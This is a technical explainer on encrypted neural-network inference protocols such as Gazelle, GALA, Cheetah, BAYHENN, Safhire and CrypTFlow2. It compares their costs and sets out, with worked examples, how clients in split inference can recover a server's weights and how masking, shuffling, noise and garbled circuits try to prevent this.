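Gazelle took 9.2 milliseconds to apply five 5-by-5 filters to a 28-by-28 image, moving two pixels at a time. GELU-Net's Conv-1 starts with the same kind of layer, and the server seems to have taken more than 40 seconds to compute all of Conv-1's linear layers. Most of the gap probably comes from Gazelle's use of packed ciphertexts instead of Paillier, though the machines also differed and GELU-Net ran a Python library.

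### Fresh noise at every layer

Gazelle can use such small parameters only because the client's re-encryption resets the noise after every layer. If each layer added 30 bits to the noise and the server computed ten layers in a row, the noise would grow by 300 bits, far too many for a 60-bit q. A larger q would require longer polynomials, and both would slow every operation.

Juvekar and colleagues describe this re-encryption as "an interactive bootstrapping procedure". On their machine, decrypting a ciphertext took 0.125 milliseconds and encrypting a new one took 0.186, so the client can refresh 2,048 numbers in about a third of a millisecond of computing time.

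Starting afresh also lets the parties choose different parameters for each layer. *Cheetah* (Reagen, Choi and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of the noise in each layer to pick the fastest settings that still decrypt correctly. Compared with Gazelle, this made the server's work up to 5.5 times faster on ResNet-50 and up to 11.7 times faster on VGG16, both image classifiers. *Cheetah* also has the server multiply first and rotate the products afterwards, so the multiplication no longer magnifies the noise from rotation. The lower noise allowed still faster settings, and the combined speedup reached 79 times at best and 13.5 times on average (harmonic mean).

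Even so, the server remained almost 10,000 times slower than inference on unencrypted data. To close the gap, Reagen and colleagues designed a special-purpose chip. They estimated that it would run ResNet-50 at nearly the speed of unencrypted inference, using 30 watts and occupying 545 square millimeters, about the size of a large data-center GPU. These figures come from a design study and cover only the server's computation.

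### Postponing and sharing rotations

*GALA* (2021), by Zhang, Xin and Wu, who had earlier worked on GELU-Net, improves Gazelle's linear layers. It reports that activation functions took only about 2% of Gazelle's running time on large image networks. Linear layers took nearly all the rest, and most of that time went to rotations. In their tests, a rotation took 56 times as long as an addition and 34 times as long as a multiplication.

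GALA reduces the number of rotations in convolutions by first adding all the encrypted products that need the same rotation, then rotating the sum once. This gives the same result as rotating each product and then adding them. Gazelle's method, as GALA describes it, rotates the products for each group of input channels separately before adding them. For 128 channels of 16 by 16 pixels and 128 1-by-1 filters, GALA's method cuts the number of rotations from 1,792 to 112.

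Across ResNet-50, GALA cut the number of full rotations from 1,464,119 to 30,615 and the running time on a local network from 277 seconds to about 33. Zhang, Xin and Wu timed a rotation at about 0.18 milliseconds, so rotations would take about 260 of the original 277 seconds but only about 5 of the 33. Most of the remaining time must go to the 2.9 million multiplications and as many additions, numbers that GALA leaves almost unchanged. Reducing rotations further would therefore save little time on this network.

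GALA's speedup over Gazelle may be smaller than these numbers suggest. For the layer with 128 channels and 1-by-1 filters, Zhang, Xin and Wu measured 321 milliseconds with Gazelle's published code and reported a ninefold speedup. Juvekar and colleagues had reported 107 milliseconds for a layer of the same size on an older processor, which would make the speedup about threefold. The two groups may not have timed exactly the same steps, but the 321-millisecond baseline looks slow.

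In fully connected layers, GALA leaves out the final rotations of the hybrid method. The server sends the partial sums to the client, which decrypts them and then adds them up, a step that takes almost no computation on unencrypted data. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and one output, this removes all 11 rotations and makes the computation 59 times faster on a local network. Over a connection with a 13-millisecond round trip, both versions take about 19 milliseconds.

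This shortcut is safe in Gazelle because the server adds random numbers to everything it sends. In split inference, the client would see the partial sums. In the two-row example above, it would decrypt (4, 12, 12, 5) instead of 16 and 17, which gives it four equations in the server's weights instead of two. A server that wants to protect its weights should therefore finish the sums before replying. Adding before rotating in convolutions doesn't have this drawback, since the client receives the same result either way.

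### Multiplying without rotations

In 2022, Huang, Lu and colleagues removed the rotations in a system also named Cheetah, which is unrelated to the one by Reagen and colleagues. They put the numbers in the coefficients of the polynomial instead of in slots. Multiplying two polynomials produces coefficients that are sums of products, so with the right arrangement some of them are the weighted sums the layer needs.

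The hidden layer from the earlier two-layer example had the weights [[2, −1], [1, 3]], the constants (1, 0) and the input (1, 4). The client encrypts the polynomial 1 + 4X. The server writes each row of weights backwards, one row after the other, as −1 + 2X + 3X² + X³. The product is

(1 + 4X)(−1 + 2X + 3X² + X³) = −1 − 2X + 11X² + 13X³ + 4X⁴.

The coefficients of X and X³ are −2 and 13, which are the two weighted sums. Adding the constants gives −1 and 13, the same pre-activations as before. The weights in each row have to be in reverse order so that the products of each weight and its input all land on the same power of X. In the first row, 2X times 1 and −1 times 4X both contribute to the coefficient of X.

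The other coefficients are by-products, and the server has to remove or mask them before it replies. For example, the coefficient 11 is 3·1 + 2·4. It mixes weights from both neurons, so revealing it would give the client an extra equation in those weights.

This encoding also keeps the noise lower because the coefficients of the server's polynomial are the weights themselves, which are usually small. Encoding the same weights in slots can produce coefficients as large as p.

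However, each ciphertext the server returns holds fewer useful results than in the hybrid method. With 2,048 coefficients, a polynomial holds two rows of 1,024 weights, so the layer with 128 outputs takes 64 multiplications, as many as in the hybrid method, but returns 64 ciphertexts with two results in each. Cutting the matrix into blocks of 32 rows and 64 columns reduces the number of returned ciphertexts to 4, still with 64 multiplications, and the client then sends 16. The hybrid method returns a single ciphertext for the same layer.

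The results also come out in an inconvenient order for the next layer. In split inference, the client decrypts them anyway and can reorder them before encrypting them again, so the encoding suits this strategy well. The order would be a serious problem if the server had to continue on its own, because rearranging encrypted numbers takes rotations.

### Encrypted matrix multiplication in 2025 and 2026

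Recent work still uses rotations. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), the server packs several inputs into one ciphertext and processes them together, but still computes its fully connected layer using rotations, multiplications by known weights and sums over slots. An adjustable setting in this layer reduces the number of rotation keys the server needs.

The server can also save work by using the zeros in a network's weights. If a whole diagonal of the weight matrix is zero, the server can skip both the multiplication and the rotation for it. *Diagonal Packing for Efficient Homomorphic Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2026) and *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) deal with such sparse matrices. *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond* (2026) instead looks for network architectures that run fast under encryption.

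Other researchers are using faster hardware. *FAME* (2025) speeds up encrypted matrix multiplication with FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The frameworks *Cerium* (2025) and *TurboFHE* (2026) run encrypted inference on several GPUs at once, and TurboFHE is meant for large language models.

When the client has many inputs, the server can compute an encrypted linear layer as an ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs do especially well. Suppose the client has 2,048 inputs, each a list of 1,024 numbers, and packs them as CryptoNets does, with one ciphertext for each position in the list. Each output of the layer is then a weighted sum of whole ciphertexts. Multiplying a ciphertext by a single weight multiplies all its coefficients by that weight, so the server can write the 1,024 ciphertexts as the rows of a table and multiply its weight matrix by the table.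 This takes no rotations, and the server can use the same highly optimized software as for unencrypted matrices. The 2025 paper *Fast homomorphic linear algebra with BLAS* develops this connection between encrypted and ordinary matrix multiplication. BLAS is the standard set of routines for ordinary matrix arithmetic.

As with CryptoNets, a clinic with a single image would gain nothing from this layout. A long prompt to a language model suits it better because each linear layer applies the same weights to every token (a word or piece of a word), so the tokens can share the slots.

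## How the client can recover the server's weights

In split inference, the client encrypts the input a to each linear layer and decrypts the output z, so it knows both. The only unknowns in z = Wa + b are the server's W and b, and each prediction gives the client more equations for them. A stronger encryption scheme would not prevent this, because the client holds the key.

### Solving for a layer

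A neuron with n inputs has n weights and one constant, so the client has to find n + 1 numbers. Each query gives it one equation per neuron, so after n + 1 queries it can solve for every neuron's weights and constant. The client only has to avoid inputs that are combinations of its other inputs with coefficients that add up to 1. For example, (1, 1) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the client could predict its output by averaging the other two outputs.

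In matrix form, the client writes its inputs as the columns of a matrix A, adds a row of ones underneath, and writes the pre-activations as the columns of Z. Then

[W b] · [A; 1] = Z, so [W b] = Z · [A; 1]⁻¹.

The hidden layer from the earlier two-layer example had W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]] and b = (1, 0). Three queries are enough:

| Client's input | Decrypted pre-activations | What the client works out |
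|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | b = (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | First column of W: (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | Second column of W: (0, 3) − (1, 0) = (−1, 3) |

The same queries also give away the output layer. ReLU leaves the three pre-activations unchanged, so the client sends back (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3), and it decrypts the outputs −1, 11 and 0. If the output neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ and constant c, then

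w₁ + c = −1,
3w₁ + w₂ + c = 11,
3w₂ + c = 0.

The only solution is w₁ = 5, w₂ = 2 and c = −6. With three predictions, the client has all nine numbers in the network. Adding layers would not protect the server, because each prediction passes through every layer and gives the client equations for each one. The number of queries the client needs depends on the layer with the most inputs.

One of GELU-Net's test networks for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and a hidden layer of 300 neurons. That layer has 784 · 300 + 300 = 235,500 unknown weights and biases, and 785 queries give the client exactly that many equations. Zhang and colleagues measured 107 seconds per prediction on this network, so a client could have copied the layer in just under a day.

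Ordinary prediction services also leak their weights, but much more slowly. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) compares attacks on services that show the client only the network's final scores. Recovering the weights directly took about 10 queries per weight for two-layer networks and about 200 for networks with up to four layers. Split inference reveals 300 weights per query in the 784-to-300 layer.

### Convolutions

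A convolution reuses the same few weights all over the image, so one query produces many equations for them. A 5-by-5 filter on a single-channel image has 25 weights and a constant, which makes 26 unknowns. Moving the filter two pixels at a time across a 28-by-28 image gives 12 · 12 = 144 positions, and each position gives an equation. A single image can therefore be enough to find all the unknowns, as long as its patches vary enough for 26 of the equations to be independent, whereas a blank image would give the same equation at every position.

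Pooling on the server does not prevent this. The average of four pre-activations is still a weighted sum of pixels with the same 26 unknowns. In LeNet-5, GELU-Net's larger test network, the server pools after each convolution and returns only the averages. Assuming unpadded images and 2-by-2 pooling, the count is:

| Layer of LeNet-5 | Unknowns per filter or neuron | Equations per query | Queries needed |
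|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with 6 filters | 26 | 144 | 1 |
| Convolution with 16 filters | 151 | 16 | 10 |
| Fully connected, 120 neurons | 257 | 1 | 257 |
| Fully connected, 84 neurons | 121 | 1 | 121 |
| Output, 10 neurons | 85 | 1 | 85 |

The client could recover all 44,426 of the network's weights and constants from 257 predictions. At GELU-Net's 85.5 seconds per prediction, this would take about six hours.

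### Natural inputs and chosen inputs

How close a client gets to these minimum numbers depends on what it sends. A semi-honest client that submits only real images and saves what it decrypts gets equations that are harder to solve accurately, because real images resemble each other and small rounding errors can become large errors in the solution. It may also be unable to recover some weights. If a corner pixel is black in every image, no equation contains the weight attached to it, and the same is true of the outgoing weights of a hidden neuron that ReLU always sets to zero. But these weights have no effect on the images the client cares about, so it can set them to any value and still have a working copy.

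A client that picks its own images can repeat the attack from the worked example by sending an all-zero image and then images with a single bright pixel. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack and concludes that the client recovers W and b exactly. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) also starts from this attack. The client follows every step of the protocol, and the server cannot reject unusual images because it sees only ciphertexts.

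A malicious client can go further and choose the input to every layer, not only the first. (Chen and Fan show that tampering with intermediate values can expose weights even when the server masks the pre-activations, which the next section takes up.)

Chosen inputs can also bring the number of queries far below n + 1. Suppose the client sends (100, 10,000) to the hidden layer of the example. It decrypts −9,799 and 30,100, and since

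−9,799 = −1 · 10,000 + 2 · 100 + 1,
30,100 = 3 · 10,000 + 1 · 100 + 0,

it can read off all six numbers after one query. This works whenever the weights are integers of limited size, which they have to be under Paillier encryption. A Paillier message can have 2,048 bits, enough room for more than a hundred 16-bit weights side by side, so the layer with 784 inputs would take about seven queries instead of 785.

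### GELU-Net's limit on queries

Zhang and colleagues limit the number of training rounds to keep the client from solving these equations. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² + m unknowns, and each round of training gives the client m equations. Training changes the weights between rounds, but the client computes those changes itself, except for one unknown factor, the learning rate (the size of the training steps). This factor brings the total to m² + m + 1 unknowns, so the client needs m + 2 rounds to solve for them. The server therefore draws a random limit below m + 2 and switches to another client when it reaches the limit. It may return to the first client later.

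The safety margin is small even for training. If the limit is m + 1, the client is one equation short, and the missing value is the learning rate. The learning rate is usually a round number such as 0.1 or 0.01, so the client can try a few and see which produces plausible weights.

For prediction, the limit mostly fails:

- **The weights stay the same.** In training, other clients change the weights by unknown amounts while the first client is away, which makes its old equations much less useful. In prediction, equations from January and June belong to the same system, so the server would need a lifetime limit per client.
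- **Clients can pool their equations.** Two clients with 400 queries each have enough for the 784-input layer, and so does one client with two accounts. To be safe, the hospital from the first section would have to sell fewer than 785 predictions in total, to all its customers together.
- **The smallest layers fall first.** LeNet-5's output layer needs 85 queries and its first convolution needs one. No limit protects a layer that the client can solve with one prediction.

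Zhang and colleagues prove that, below the limit, infinitely many weight matrices fit the client's equations. This holds if the weights can be any real numbers, but even then the client can predict some of the layer's outputs. In the small example, a client that has sent only (0, 0) and (1, 0) knows b and the first column of W. It knows nothing about the second column, yet it can predict the layer's response to (5, 0) or (−3, 0). More generally, the client can work out the response to any combination of its earlier inputs. Since real images have a lot in common, a few hundred queries might let it predict the 784-input layer's response to most new digits fairly well. The actual weights are also integers of limited size, which is why the query (100, 10,000) could expose three unknowns per neuron with one equation.

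### BAYHENN's random weights

In *BAYHENN*, published a year after GELU-Net, Xie, Wu and Sun (2019) tried to do without a limit. Their server uses a Bayesian neural network, in which training produces a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Theirs are normal distributions, each with its own mean and variance. For each prediction, the server draws several complete sets of weights (four in the digit experiment) and runs them side by side. The client decrypts one version of every pre-activation for each set of weights, applies the activation function to each version, and averages the final outputs.

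The client's equations now contain random errors, because they come from different random draws of the weights. Xie and colleagues compare this to learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors, which is the basis of lattice encryption. They argue that if cryptographers cannot solve such equations, the client cannot either, so the server can answer any number of queries. The randomness reduced accuracy only slightly. BAYHENN classified 98.93% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.05% for an ordinary network.

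In *Learning Model with Error*, Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020) refuted the security claim with theory and experiments. They defined which queries an attacker may send the server under two threat models, semi-honest and malicious. Against a single-layer BAYHENN network, a semi-honest client recovers all the parameters. For deeper networks, a client that is malicious or makes more queries recovers a model as good as the Bayesian one. A malicious client has an advantage because it can choose the input to every layer and so treat each one as a single-layer network.

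Wong and colleagues conclude that BAYHENN's security requires more than the LWE assumption guarantees. The problem of recovering BAYHENN's weights resembles LWE but lacks two of its features.

In LWE, the solver receives a·s + e mod q, where a is random, s is the secret and e is the error. The products wrap around q many times, so the results look like random numbers between 0 and q − 1, and their average is about q/2 whatever s is. BAYHENN's pre-activations must not wrap around, because the client would then apply ReLU to the wrong number. Without wrapping, the noisy linear equations are easy to solve with least squares, the standard way to fit a line through scattered points.

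Second, BAYHENN's client chooses its own inputs and can repeat them, whereas an LWE solver has to work with random coefficients it cannot choose. Suppose a weight has mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. If the client sends the same image with a single bright pixel 2,500 times, it gets 10,000 draws of the weight plus the constant, at four draws per query, and their average is off by only about 0.001. The client estimates the constant separately by sending the zero image. The server has little room to increase the randomness, because the average of four draws still has to give an accurate prediction.

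Convolutions seem to have even less protection in BAYHENN. The server samples a filter once per set of weights and slides it over the whole image, so all the equations from that image involve the same sampled filter. The client can solve for that filter exactly, as before, then average the filters from different predictions.

### Shuffling the neurons

Most later defenses reuse an idea from the protocols of 2006 to 2008, in which the server sends the pre-activations in random order and restores the original order afterwards.

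Biswas and colleagues use this in Safhire, a split-inference system for image classifiers. The server draws a new random order for each layer and each prediction. Their analysis shows that, in the first layer, the client can still work out which numbers come from the same neuron. In the same small example, suppose the client sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). It gets back {1, 0}, {3, 1} and {5, 2}, each pair in random order. Because the first input rises in equal steps, each neuron's three pre-activations must be evenly spaced. The only evenly spaced sequence starting from 1 is 1, 3, 5, and the only one starting from 0 is 0, 1, 2. So one neuron has constant 1 and weight 2 on the first input, and the other has constant 0 and weight 1. By repeating this for every input, the client recovers the layer except for the order of its neurons.

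Biswas and colleagues argue that the unknown output order still protects the model. A layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, and they knew of no attack that could work without the correct one. In later layers, where the server also reorders what the client sends back, they find that a client sending crafted vectors learns only which weight values occur and how often.

The client can steal the network without knowing the original order of its hidden neurons. Swapping the two hidden neurons in the example changes W to [[1, 3], [2, −1]], b to (0, 1) and the output weights to (2, 5). The input (1, 4) now gives hidden pre-activations of 13 and −1, and the output is 2·13 + 5·0 − 6 = 20, the same as before. Every network has many such equivalent versions, and recovering any one of them is enough. The client only needs the order to stay the same from one query to the next.

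Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, built an attack on this idea. They attacked two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, in a setting where the client sees the inputs and outputs of all linear layers in a new random order each time. The attack has three steps:

1. The client sends the same prompt thousands of times. The protocols they studied introduce tiny random rounding errors, so the activations come out almost, but not exactly, the same.
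2. The client matches each number in one list to the closest number in another. Li and colleagues use a general matching algorithm, although sorting both lists would give an equally good match. They matched more than 98% of the numbers correctly.
3. The client solves the linear equations, as it would without shuffling.

Because the lists are nearly identical, the equations are nearly redundant and the solution is sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues compensated by sending 16 times as many queries as the largest layer has inputs, which came to 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated the cost at about one dollar based on the price of unencrypted queries, but encrypted queries would cost much more.

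They measured the stolen models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen, after brief further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The raw copies are clearly worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of training nearly closed the gap. The recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and Li and colleagues did not test models near the size of current ones. Their attack also supports the earlier suspicion that a client could track neurons through the reshuffling in the 2008 protocol of Piva and colleagues.

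Li and colleagues did not attack Safhire, which would be harder to attack in one respect because it rounds activations heavily, typically to 4 bits. With only 16 possible values, many neurons in a layer have the same activation, and the client cannot tell them apart by value. The pre-activations are finer, at 8 to 16 bits. A client could perhaps recover the first layer using the evenly spaced inputs, use it to compute the second layer's inputs in a consistent order, and repeat the process for later layers. It is an open question whether this would work despite the rounding, but the number of possible orders is no longer a reason to think that Safhire is safe.

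### Noise on the pre-activations

The server could also add random noise to each pre-activation before returning it. As in BAYHENN, the client can reduce the noise by averaging. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the client repeats a query N times, the average is off by only about σ/√N. The server can't prevent this by giving repeated queries the same noise, because it can't tell that two ciphertexts encrypt the same input. Noise therefore raises the number of queries the client needs, but the server must still limit queries. It can set a higher limit than it could without noise, but its predictions are less accurate.

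Biswas and colleagues prove that if noise on each number already provides some differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the data behind it), shuffling strengthens the guarantee. They suggest that the small amount of noise added by the encryption itself may be enough to satisfy this condition. That is doubtful, because the client rounds this noise away when it decrypts, which is why Safhire's results are exact, and noise that the client can remove doesn't hide anything. They more or less concede this in their discussion, where they write that confidentiality rests on shuffling when inference is exact. For a formal guarantee, the server would have to add enough noise to change the decrypted numbers. Biswas and colleagues leave to future work how much accuracy this would lose and how the guarantee weakens over repeated queries.

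Li and colleagues also regard noise as only a partial defense. They recommend hiding some values from the client so that it never has both the input and the output of the same linear layer. The equations then have unknowns on both sides, so the client can't solve them. However, the hidden steps require a more resource-intensive protocol between the two parties.

### When the leak does not matter

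If the weights are public, the client learns nothing new by recovering them. It could also run the network itself, which would keep its data private without encryption. For the digit recognizers in this section, that would take a fraction of a second on a laptop. Split inference with public weights makes sense mainly when the network is too large for the client's machine, and the client must still be able to encrypt and decrypt the numbers at every layer.

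The leak is also harmless when the client owns the model and only rents the server, or when it has a license that includes the weights. In GELU-Net's setting, several clients train a model together and may all be entitled to it. Zhang and colleagues still wanted to prevent the leak, because the weights could reveal some of the other clients' training data.

None of these exceptions applies to the hospital, so it should choose its software carefully. Biswas and colleagues name two tools, nGraph-HE2 and the hybrid mode of Concrete-ML, that let the client compute activation functions in the clear and see every pre-activation, without any of these defenses.

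## How masking and garbled circuits hide the intermediate values

Gazelle divides the work between server and client much as split inference does, but its client never sees a pre-activation. The server masks every number before returning it, and the two parties then compute the activation function jointly, without either seeing its input. A client that follows the protocol decrypts only random numbers, which it can't use to solve for the weights.

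### Gazelle's three steps

All numbers in Gazelle are whole numbers modulo p, and the upper half of the range stands for negative values. Once the server has computed an encrypted pre-activation Enc(z), Juvekar and colleagues have the parties take three steps:

1. The server picks a random mask r between 0 and p − 1, adds it to the ciphertext and sends Enc(z + r). The client decrypts z + r.
2. The client enters z + r into a garbled circuit and the server enters r, along with a second random mask r′. The circuit computes ReLU(z) + r′ and gives the result to the client.
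3. The client encrypts this number and sends it back. The server subtracts r′ from the ciphertext and has Enc(ReLU(z)), the input to the next linear layer.

The earlier two-layer example had the hidden pre-activations −1 and 13. With p = 101, the exchange could go like this:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation z | −1, stored as 100 | 13 |
| Server's mask r | 40 | 95 |
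| Client decrypts z + r | 39 | 7 |
| Circuit computes ReLU(z) internally | 0 | 13 |
| Server's new mask r′ | 20 | 60 |
| Client receives ReLU(z) + r′ | 20 | 73 |
| Server subtracts r′ from the returned ciphertext | Enc(0) | Enc(13) |

The client learns nothing about the first neuron from the 39, because for every z, exactly one of the 101 possible masks gives 39, and the server picks each mask with equal probability. Repeating the query, which worked against BAYHENN, doesn't help here because the average of many masked values is about 50 for every z. The masked numbers can wrap around, unlike BAYHENN's, because the circuit removes the masks before it applies ReLU.

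The client could still learn something from the ciphertext's noise, which depends on the weights and can be read by anyone with the secret key. Juvekar and colleagues therefore require "function privacy", meaning that the client can use the returned ciphertext and the key to learn the message but nothing else about the server's computation. The usual method is to add an encryption of zero with much larger noise.

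The client still learns the number and sizes of the layers, and the server learns the size of the image. Gazelle hides filter sizes, strides, and which layers are convolutions. The server can also disguise the layer sizes by padding them, which takes extra computation. The client still receives the predictions, which are enough for the slower attacks that Chen and Fan compare.

### Inside the garbled circuit

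The circuit consists of ordinary logic gates on bits. Its first part adds the client's z + r to the server's p − r and subtracts p if the sum is p or more, which recovers z. For the first neuron, the sum is 39 + 61 = 100. The second part replaces z with zero if it is larger than p/2, because values above p/2 represent negative numbers. The third part adds r′, again modulo p.

To keep these bits secret, one party "garbles" the circuit. Suppose the server does this. For every wire, it makes up two random 128-bit labels, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. An AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c then becomes a table of four ciphertexts in random order:

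- the label for c = 1, locked with the labels for a = 1 and b = 1;
- the label for c = 0, locked with each of the other three pairs of input labels.

The client holds one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four entries. It gets a label for c but cannot tell whether that label means 0 or 1. It works through the rest of the circuit the same way, and the server reveals what the labels mean only for the final outputs.

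The client still needs the labels for its own input bits. It can't ask for them openly, because the server would learn the bits, and the server can't send both labels for a wire, because the client could then evaluate the circuit on several inputs. The client and server therefore use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the sender offers two messages and the receiver gets the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

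Garbling suits activation functions better than linear layers. A ReLU circuit grows in proportion to the number of values, but a circuit for a fully connected layer would need a multiplier for every weight. Homomorphic encryption suits linear layers better than activation functions, so Juvekar and colleagues combine it with garbling.

### What hiding the values costs

A garbled circuit is safe for only one use, so the parties need new ones for every prediction. They can prepare much of this before the client has an image, in an "offline" phase, which leaves less to do in the "online" phase. Juvekar and colleagues measured both:

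| Operation | Offline time | Online time | Offline traffic | Online traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ReLUs | 89 ms | 201 ms | 5.43 MB | 1.68 MB |
| 10,000 ReLUs | 551 ms | 1,307 ms | 54.3 MB | 16.8 MB |
| 1,000 max pools (2 by 2) | 164 ms | 426 ms | 15.6 MB | 8.39 MB |
| 2,048 squares | 0.5 ms | 1.4 ms | 0 | 0.093 MB |

In split inference, 1,000 pre-activations fit in a single ciphertext, so the round trip takes 64 kilobytes of traffic, and the client spends about 0.3 milliseconds decrypting and encrypting. Hiding the same values from the client takes more than 7 megabytes, over a hundred times as much.

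Squares are far cheaper because they need no garbled circuit. The client decrypts c = z + r and sends back encryptions of c and c². Since

z² = c² − 2rc + r²,

and the server knows r, it can compute Enc(z²) using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The 93 kilobytes in the table are about three ciphertexts, one to the client and two back.

These differences carry over to whole networks. The table compares Gazelle with the fastest earlier system that Juvekar and colleagues list for each network. The figures combine the offline and online phases. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

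| Network | Gazelle | Fastest earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one convolution, squaring | 0.03 s, 0.5 MB | MiniONN: 1.28 s |
| MNIST, one convolution, ReLU | 0.20 s, 8.0 MB | Chameleon: 2.7 s, 12.9 MB |
| MNIST, two convolutions, ReLU and max pooling | 0.81 s, 70.0 MB | EzPC: 5.1 s, 501 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 s, 1,236 MB | MiniONN: 544 s, 9,272 MB |

For the first network, Juvekar and colleagues give the traffic as 0.5 MB in their results but 0.05 MB in their introduction. The larger number must be right, since 0.05 MB would not even hold two 32-kilobyte ciphertexts. (Their traffic totals for MiniONN on the small networks also look mixed up, so the table leaves out the one for the first network.)

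MiniONN, from 2017, also uses garbled circuits for comparisons, but its linear layers use random numbers that the parties prepare in advance with homomorphic encryption, some for every multiplication. Most of Gazelle's advantage over MiniONN comes from its faster linear layers. On CIFAR-10, the offline phase takes 9.34 of Gazelle's 12.9 seconds and 940 of its 1,236 megabytes, so a client that prepares in advance waits 3.56 seconds for its answer.

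### CHEETAH's distorted values

The group behind GELU-Net looked for a middle course. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *CHEETAH*, let the client compute in the clear again, but on a distorted version of each pre-activation. (This CHEETAH, in capitals, is unrelated to the two systems named Cheetah, one by Reagen and colleagues and one by Huang, Lu and colleagues.)

For each neuron, the server picks a random factor v, which may be negative, and a small random error δ. The client ends up with

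y = v(z + δ).

The server scales each product in the weighted sum by v, hides it with a separate random number, and sends it to the client without adding the products together. It chooses the random numbers so that they add up to vδ. The client decrypts the products and adds them itself, so the server doesn't have to perform any rotations.

The client can't simply apply ReLU to y, because a negative v reverses the sign. The server therefore sends two correction numbers in advance, encrypted under a key of its own. They are m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1/v if v is positive, and m₁ = 1/v and m₂ = −1/v if v is negative. The client computes

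m₁·y + m₂·ReLU(y)

on these ciphertexts, which always gives an encryption of ReLU(z + δ). Take z = 13, δ = 1 and v = −2. The client sees y = −28, so ReLU(y) = 0, and the formula gives −0.5 · (−28) = 14, which is z + δ. The client can't decrypt this result because only the server has the key. It subtracts a random number s from the result and returns it, along with s encrypted under the client's key. The server decrypts the first, adds it to the second and has the activation encrypted under the client's key, ready for the next layer.

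Zhang and colleagues found that CHEETAH computed 10,000 ReLUs in 0.47 milliseconds, compared with 843 milliseconds for Gazelle on the same machines. On VGG-16, CHEETAH took 12 seconds and Gazelle took 1,731. The error δ changes the activations slightly, but it hardly affected accuracy in their tests.

CHEETAH's security proof is less convincing. It treats the numbers the client decrypts as indistinguishable from random ones, because v and the added numbers are random. But the client needs the sign of y, so y can't wrap around, and its size still depends on z. If the server draws v and δ in the same way for every neuron, a neuron with z = 100 produces values about ten times as large on average as one with z = 10. A client that repeats a query many times could therefore estimate the relative sizes of the pre-activations. CHEETAH hides much more than GELU-Net, but it doesn't seem to offer the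 complete protection of Gazelle's masks.

### Cheaper replacements for garbled circuits

Published estimates differ on how much of Gazelle's running time the activation functions take. GALA puts their share at about 2% on large networks. Two years earlier, members of the same group reported in CHEETAH that the garbled circuits for a single VGG-16 layer, with 3.2 million ReLUs, took 263 seconds. That is 15% of Gazelle's total for the network, and VGG-16 has twelve other convolutional layers. The two measurements are hard to reconcile unless GALA left out part of the activation functions' running time.

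Delphi, a 2020 system by Mishra and colleagues, keeps the garbled circuits but moves the homomorphic encryption to the offline phase. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues outline the method in their slides for *MUSE*. Before the client has its input x, it encrypts a random vector ρ, and the server returns an encryption of Wρ − s, where s is random. The server also garbles its circuits, and the client collects labels for the inputs it already knows. Once the client has x, it sends x − ρ unencrypted, and the server computes W(x − ρ) + s with ordinary arithmetic. The two results add up to Wx, so the client and server hold masked shares of the layer's output, as in Gazelle. This gives the client its answer sooner but doesn't reduce the total work.

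*CrypTFlow2* (Rathee et al., 2020) replaces the garbled circuits. Computing ReLU only requires finding out whether z is negative, and the paper reduces this to the "millionaires' problem", in which two parties learn which of their secret numbers is larger.

Suppose the parties use 8-bit numbers, work modulo 256, and hold 150 and 119 as their shares of z = 13 (150 + 119 = 269, which is 13 modulo 256). The top bit of z shows whether it is negative. To find it, they add the top bits of their shares, 1 and 0, to the carry from the lower seven bits, and check whether the sum is odd or even. The lower bits are 22 and 119, so there is a carry if 22 + 119 is more than 127, which is the same as 22 being more than 127 − 119 = 8. One party knows the 22 and the other knows the 8, so this is a millionaires' problem. The answer is yes, so the carry is 1. The sum 1 + 0 + 1 is even, so the top bit of z is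 0 and z is not negative. In the actual protocol, each party gets only a random share of the answer.

To compare two long numbers, the parties cut them into pieces of, say, four bits. A number is smaller if its upper piece is smaller, or if the upper pieces are equal and its lower piece is smaller. The parties compare each pair of pieces with an oblivious transfer from a table of 16 entries and then merge the results in pairs. The traffic for one comparison of 32-bit numbers has fallen steadily since:

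| Protocol | Bits sent per comparison |
|---|---|
| Garbled circuit | 16,384 |
| CrypTFlow2 (2020) | 3,844 |
| Cheetah (2022) | 336 |
| SecONNds (2025) | Under 256 |

The new method takes more rounds, nine instead of two for a ReLU with shares modulo a prime, as in Gazelle. Rathee and colleagues found that this hardly matters for large layers, because thousands of comparisons can share each round. For all the ReLUs in ResNet-50, their protocol needed 8.55 gibibytes of traffic, compared with 84 for garbled circuits. The time fell from 267.5 seconds to 28 on a local network, and from 43 minutes to about two between Europe and the eastern United States, where traffic matters most. Their system was the first two-party one to run networks of this size, which classify full-sized photographs into a thousand categories.

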